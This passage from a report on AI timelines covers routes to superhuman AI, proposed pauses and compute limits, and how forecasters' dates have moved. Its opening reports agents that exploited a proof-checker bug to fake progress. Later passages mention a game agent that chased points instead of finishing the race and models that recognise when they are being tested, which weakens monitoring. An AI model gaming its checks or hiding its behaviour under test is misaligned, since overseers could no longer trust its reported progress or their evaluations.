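A collective can also learn to exploit flaws in how its work is checked. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. In a research team, a flaw like this could make progress appear to speed up sharply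 when it had actually stopped.

Collectives of AI agents depend on the main route, since someone must first build agents good enough to join one. They would mainly affect the route's last steps, because agents that individually match good researchers might together do superhuman research. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

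### If language models find the successor

Even if today's method can't produce superhuman AI directly, it could produce a model that invents a method that can. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, says in Transformer that scaling might not solve continual learning, but a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". In that case, Byrnes could be right that language models can't become superintelligent, and Patel could also have been right that superhuman AI would arrive soon.

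This lowers the standard today's method has to meet. Language models would only need to be good enough at AI research to find and test a method that could learn like people, understand what happens when a glass falls or manage companies, even if they could not do so themselves. They could start from existing ideas, including JEPA, Silver's agents and the large literature on how the brain learns, and try far more combinations than human teams have time for.

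Marblestone himself doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks going outside the current paradigm will be too hard for language models. In Epoch AI's experiment, models that had not seen a recent human training method failed to invent anything as good, which supports his view. Finding a new paradigm should be harder still, because an unfamiliar method often does worse than a mature one at first. A researcher needs the judgement to persist with it anyway, which seems to be the weakest part of AI's research taste.

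However, the models don't have to do it alone. If AI doubles the speed of human researchers, an idea that was ten years away is five years away. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. The large companies are already looking for them, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. These companies have the most chips and the best AI assistants, so they could adopt a rival's discovery quickly or make it first.

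### How the alternatives would change the risk

The alternatives differ in how much warning they would give, how many chips they need and whether they would inherit habits from human text. The table's entries are rough judgements based on how each design works.

| Development | Warning | Compute needed | Habits from human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up language models | Years of visible progress, though companies may hide their best models | Very large | Yes, though heavy RL may weaken them |
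| World models | Probably gradual, as data are slow to collect | Large | Few, unless joined to a language model |
| RL from experience alone | Uncertain; skill in games may say little about the next step | Large | None |
| Neurosymbolic systems | Probably gradual | From very small to large | Yes, if they include a language model |
| Brain-like AI | Possibly only weeks or months | Possibly small | Few or none |
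| Collectives of agents | Gradual, as they grow from existing agents | Large, rising with the number of agents | Yes, if they consist of language models |
| A successor found by AI | Depends on what the company discloses | Large for the search, unknown for the result | Depends on the design |

Marblestone thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by developing language models first. A system that predicts human writing picks up a rough version of ordinary human values, which developers can adjust. An agent that learns only from reward lacks this starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race, because circling scored more.

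Byrnes is more pessimistic, because he thinks the advantage will disappear in any case. He argues that to go far beyond human knowledge, an AI must search for whatever actions achieve its goals, and that this makes it ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent that. He thinks this applies equally to a brain-like AI and to a language model modified to discover things for itself. One reader objects that an agent built on human imitation might keep humanlike goals as it improved. The outcome could depend on how much of the original training survives years of further learning.

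In Wired's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver proposes letting agents develop inside simulations, where researchers can watch how they treat others, including less intelligent agents. This would catch an agent that openly mistreats others, but it would be less useful if the agent could tell it was being tested.

### Stopping on purpose

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman disclosed the pause in an essay of 30 November, writing that it came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". A leading company can therefore interrupt its own progress, but pausing alone gives its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI's leaders now want limits that apply to everyone.

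In his essay of 22 November, Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a level of ability, measured partly by pretraining loss, and not exceed it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

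The proposed limit on training loss would act on the first link, better pretraining. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that loss per token isn't comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. For example, two models might predict a line of code equally well, with a total loss of 10. If one splits the line into 12 tokens and the other into 15, their average losses are 0.83 and 0.67. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model, because only its loss is below the limit. Measuring loss per character, on the same text for every company, would fix this.

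A harder problem is that companies could obey the limit and put more effort into RL, the second link. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index at almost the same loss, so a cap on loss alone could leave room for a lot of progress. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside loss, and the proposal's strength would depend on what they were and who checked them.

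Companies could also keep their strongest models for internal use. They would lose income from customers, which pays for more computing power. They would also lose the broad experience that models gain from deployment, which might be necessary to match experts in slow-moving fields. But the models could still do AI research, the step that the fast forecasts depend on most. Outsiders would have less warning because they could no longer follow progress by testing new releases.

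Chip controls limit who can buy or rent advanced processors. They affect the growth of computing power and, less directly, AI research, which needs chips for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, a company with half as many chips for experiments would still make algorithmic progress at 73% of its former pace. A company with a tenth of its rivals' training chips would be about a year behind them if effective compute grows tenfold a year and the company can copy their algorithms. Controls can therefore determine who reaches autonomous superhuman AI first, but they delay the leading companies only if they apply to those companies too.

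A negotiated pause could affect every link in the route, depending on what it covered. Suppose governments banned large training runs for a year but allowed research and chip purchases to continue. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the first run after the ban could use about 11 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Much of the delayed progress might then arrive at once, as may have happened when OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026. To avoid this, a pause would also have to limit experiments and data centre construction, which would demand much more of a company or a country.

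A fixed ceiling on training compute would become less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after four years a company could train a model within the ceiling that would originally have needed 81 times the permitted compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling to hold abilities constant.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that countries will coordinate this closely, because each would fear falling behind economically and militarily, and developers could move to places with weaker rules. They also think that a serious accident or a visible near miss could change public opinion enough to make further scaling politically impossible. Enforcement would at least be feasible while the leading systems need gigawatt campuses, which are hard to conceal. But if Byrnes is right about how little compute a brain-like AI would need, inspectors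 could miss it even if they monitored every large data centre.

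## What do forecasters expect, and how reliable are they?

Most published forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Even so, informed people disagree by more than a decade. In a discussion that Patel hosted in November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come before 2040 as after.

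### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The AI Futures Project's three-stage model, introduced in December 2025, is the most detailed model for predicting dates from measurements.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when this will happen, the forecasters extended the trend in METR's time horizons to a length that seemed sufficient, then adjusted the trend. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay the date, while AI's help with research would bring it forward. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the last, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

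The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. If its taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. In some simulations, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence within months, while in others the process stalls until the company gets more computing power.

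The AI Futures Project calls the step from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough". The model's dates for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) are therefore weak evidence about whether skill at checkable tasks would spread to management or law.

Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters run the model many times with different plausible values to get a spread of dates, then adjust the result by judgement. Eli Lifland's version gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. He also gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of taking until after 2085.

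Time horizons are a weak basis for this, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Naam adds that the 80%-success horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster engineers code with AI) as two other starting points, and they prefer coding uplift.

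Their simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20:

doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

These doublings take 21 months at five months each, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys could support, would move the date to November 2027. But if the uplift in August was really 1.2, the date would be May 2029. That figure is the top of the range in a METR study, and METR thinks the study's estimates are too low.

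Lifland and colleagues were surprised and somewhat encouraged that all three starting points gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose what level of horizon, uplift or revenue would count as full automation.

### How the forecasts moved

The table gives two of the forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
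|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December 2025 model's dates were three to five years later than those from the model behind *AI 2027*. The shift came more from changes to the model than from new evidence. The most important change was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

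The dates moved earlier again in the spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change rests on his judgement, and with a four-month doubling time, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

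METR then assessed Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues take the assessment to mean that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. All of them now expect a SAR in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028, depending on the author. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) describes a chart of their forecast dates for AI that beats top human experts. The dates moved later during 2025 and now fall between September 2027 and September 2028.

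In 2025, the forecasters moved their dates later, largely because they had lowered their estimate of the early speed-up from AI. In November 2026, they moved them earlier, largely because METR's figure for that speed-up was high. This was a reasonable response to evidence, but much of the latest change rests on measurements at a single company, and outsiders can't see most of the details.

### The November extrapolations

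Besides using their main model, Lifland and colleagues extended several trends separately to see when each would reach a SAR.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, using only simulations that match METR's findings | Median of February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
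| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The six results span about a year and a half, but most use data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. If METR overestimated the acceleration there, several of the dates would move later. Davidson's model gives its date only by assuming that self-improvement speeds up, which Davidson considers uncertain.

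The staff reports may also be exaggerated. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, since people who say AI makes them 12 times as productive might hesitate to say it makes them 1,100% more productive. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That trend covers only six months, so a straight line and a curve fitted to it can reach 100% at very different times, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

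The earliest date, February 2027, should be treated with particular care because it depends on a small set of unusual simulations. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this speed-up less than a 4% chance, so Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which it happened and looked at what came next. These simulations are a good guide if their unusual values are the true ones, but a poor guide if the model left something out or METR's estimate is wrong. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

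A surprise that big is a reason to doubt the model as well as to change its inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of their change but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were catching up with evidence they should have taken into account months earlier, and that some are now overreacting.

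### What each date refers to

Forecasts that appear to conflict often concern different events. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (Patel, 2026). He means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. That is a more demanding standard than a SAR, so his forecast differs less from Kokotajlo's than their numbers do.

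Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg forecast AGI, a weaker milestone than superhuman AI. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years and defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Legg's provisional estimate is a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of mental work an ordinary person can. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

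| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence beyond human control | About 33% by November 2027 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | By late 2028 or late 2029 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
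| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion leading to AI beyond any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion leading to AI beyond any expert | 10–20% within three years |

Legg's 65% is compatible with a much lower chance of a TED-AI by the same date, because a system could match an ordinary person at most things and still be a worse surgeon or lawyer than the best humans. Erdil and Christiano do disagree. Spread evenly over three years, Erdil's 10–20% comes to about 3–7% a year, a tenth to a fifth of Christiano's figure for the next twelve months.

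Erdil doubts that AI could keep speeding up its own development through many orders of magnitude of improvement if its supply of chips and real-world data stayed fixed. He still expects progress, and predicts that AI systems in 2027 will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", which its chief executive Dario Amodei describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all but considers it unlikely to come true. It also calls for intermediate predictions, so that people can check whether the forecast is on course before the date arrives.

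### Are people changing their minds too quickly?

Tadepalli finds the reaction to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". Some readers wrote that it made them feel physically ill. A forecaster who moves a date earlier because of METR's findings should also move it later in response to contrary evidence. Such evidence includes the OpenAI survey in which researchers put a modest value on the latest models, and Google's return to the front rank without equally good research assistants.

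Forecasters have not always moved their dates in the same direction. In 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back by several years because it thought its earlier model was too optimistic. An unexpected doubling in the pace of progress at a leading company is much stronger evidence than either of the two examples above, and should change forecasts more. However, METR's evidence concerns only AI research, so someone who already expected a SAR in 2027, but thought AI would take ten more years to match the best people in other fields, has little reason to change the second estimate.

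### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI could have large effects but expect most of them to take decades. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects depended on people slowly learning to use them and reorganising their work. They reject the idea that a single breakthrough in ability will transform the world within months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

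In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity. He does not expect recursive self-improvement to produce one.

In a September post, Narayanan separated several claims that people treat as one. A company can delegate tasks to AI without automating them completely. It can automate every task without automating the whole process, and it can automate the process without making faster progress. Faster progress is not by itself recursive self-improvement, which may not lead to an intelligence explosion.

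Narayanan's main example is software. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. A year earlier, people had expected this level of automation to make output explode and engineers obsolete. Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way. Companies can hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but people will still do the work between those tasks, which nobody has managed to write down. At the time of the post, the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was at 0%.

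He also warns that researchers can produce more without science advancing faster. Real progress is visible only in retrospect, so organisations tend to measure output instead. If everyone uses similar models, their ideas may also become more alike.

METR's report on Anthropic, published about six weeks later, counts against part of this argument, because AI does seem to have sped up progress at one company. Narayanan could reply that METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and that better benchmark scores are the sort of output people mistake for progress. But an AI company does not need its research to deepen human understanding. If the next model is better at research, it can help build a better successor even if nobody can explain why it improved.

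The human bottleneck may also be partly a choice. Narayanan thinks keeping people involved in AI research is essential for control, and he wants governments to regulate fully automated research loops. Without such rules, a company that is falling behind might remove people as soon as AI can do their work well, or even before. His forecast is therefore more likely to hold if governments adopt those rules.

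### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams shares much of this scepticism but sets out its limits. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the fast forecast into predictions of imminent recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation of the world. Williams starts by giving all three a low probability, because changes on such a scale are extremely rare and predicting them requires strong evidence.

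A "responsible" sceptic, in Williams's sense, accepts what AI can already do and doesn't assume that human thought depends on anything a machine could never copy. Williams knows of no decisive argument against the fast forecast. The best objections concern speed and scale, and suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual. Such a sceptic could therefore expect the same final outcome as Kokotajlo, but twenty years later.

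Williams also concedes that the people he affectionately calls crazy have a better forecasting record than many of their critics. Superforecasters are people who have proved unusually good at predicting world events. In a 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

### How well have forecasters done?

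Large surveys give later dates than most of the people above, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey of academics, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The AI Futures Project points out that the answers also differed depending on whether respondents were asked for the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year in which the chance would reach a given level. When the project checked prediction markets in December 2025, their combined forecast gave an even chance of AGI by 2030.

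The economic and scientific forecasts behind such dates are easier to check. Benjamin Todd, who has written about AI timelines for several years, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. His sources included his own article from March 2025 and LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. He reports that most people had underestimated how fast AI would improve (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

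| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
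| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two questions were well above the average, so most people were even further off. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

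AI advanced faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem with the standing of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

These results are good evidence that forecasters underestimated recent progress, but Todd's comparison is informal. It partly covers his own predictions and doesn't formally score everyone's accuracy on the same set of questions. The misses on mathematics, programming and time horizons could also come from one mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and a forecaster who guessed that it wouldn't would have been too low on all three.

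Most of the questions concern checkable tasks or money, so they don't test whether anyone can predict when AI will manage a company well. Most forecasters who were asked about the wider economy correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd also thinks his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his errors at the end of 2025. So we can't assume that today's forecasts underestimate AI progress just because those from 2025 did.

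Some famous predictions have erred in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions and marked four of them as missed, all because the event had not happened in time. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which probably favours extreme ones, and five is a tiny sample. Still, several of these misses overestimated how soon AI would replace people in real jobs, whereas Todd's forecasters mostly underestimated its scores on tests.

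An old AGI forecast that now seems accurate is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it appears, because the predicted dates varied so widely that one was likely to be close. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared trends in computing power with the human brain and predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which looks good now. Hans Moravec used much the same method in 1988 and predicted 2010, then changed his date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 model gave 2050.

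### Which link does each person doubt?

People who forecast similar dates can have quite different reasons, so different evidence would change their minds. The table gives each person's main doubt, using the six links of the chain from scaling to superhuman AI.

| Person | Link doubted most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, in December 2025 | 1. Inputs and pretraining | Good data may run short where synthetic text can't replace it |
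| Ord | 2. Gains from RL | A pass or fail provides very little information about a long task |
| Naam | 3. Long independent work | Agents do far worse on companies' own tasks than on METR's |
| Byrnes | 4. Lasting learning | A model with frozen weights can't build one new concept on another |
| Kokotajlo, in December 2025 | 4. Lasting learning | Continual learning and data efficiency seemed the most plausible gaps |
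| Erdil | 5. Automated research that speeds up | Self-improvement may fade without more chips and data |
| Narayanan | 5. Automated research that speeds up | People will still do the work that nobody can specify |
| Lambert | 5. Automated research that speeds up | Superhuman engineering won't supply fundamentally new ideas |
| Reed | 6. Superhuman ability in every field | Most fields lack the data, and only real use can supply them |

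Tadepalli and Williams each belong on more than one row. Tadepalli questions how much of the acceleration in link 5 comes from AI and finds the obstacle at link 6 plausible. Williams accepts the direction of both links but doubts their speed. Kokotajlo's doubt makes his forecast only slightly later, because he expects automated researchers to remove the gaps in learning fairly quickly.

If agents did messy work reliably for a year, that would answer Naam's objection but not Reed's, because Reed could reply that the work was still in software. An AI that ran a profitable chain of shops would be strong evidence against Reed, but it would not resolve Erdil's doubt that self-improvement can run on a fixed supply of chips.

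### Why the chances don't simply multiply

If six links each have a probability of 80%, multiplying them gives 26%. At 90% each the result is 53%, and at 95% it is 74%. So two people who differ only slightly about every link can disagree a lot about the whole chain.

But multiplying is correct only if each number is the chance that a link holds given that all the earlier links hold. People more often judge each link separately, even though the links are related. For example, if neural networks trained with current methods are good at learning general skills, that helps with RL, long projects and research.

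Suppose there is a 75% chance that they are, in which case each link has a 95% chance of holding. Suppose that otherwise each link has only a 35% chance. Taken separately, every link still has an 80% chance:

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80

Yet the chance that all six hold is about 55%, more than twice the simple product:

0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶ ≈ 0.55

This is because success at one link is evidence that the others will hold. If the first link holds, the chance that today's methods are the good kind rises from 75% to 89%, and the chance that the second link holds rises from 80% to 88%.

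Alternative routes raise the total further. If AI can automate research before it learns lastingly from experience, as Patel expects, link 4 is not a separate requirement. Five links at 80% give 33%. The whole chain could also fail and superhuman AI could still arrive through a world model, a brain-like design or something no one has thought of. If the chance of that were 30%, a 26% chance for the main route would become a 48% chance overall:

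0.26 + 0.74 × 0.30 ≈ 0.48

Splitting a claim into more steps can also make it look less likely than it is. If someone divides each of the six links in two and still gives every step 80%, the product drops to 7%, even though the claim is the same. To keep the original estimate, they would have to give each smaller step about 89%, but few people adjust so carefully.

A 2027 deadline, by contrast, makes a forecast less likely to come true, because every remaining link must hold quickly and delays add up. Many of the doubts in the table are about delay, and a link that takes three years longer than Kokotajlo expects has not failed. If automated research arrived a year late, sped up progress half as much as expected and then had to wait two years for data from ordinary businesses, each step would still have succeeded, but a TED-AI would not arrive until the early 2030s.
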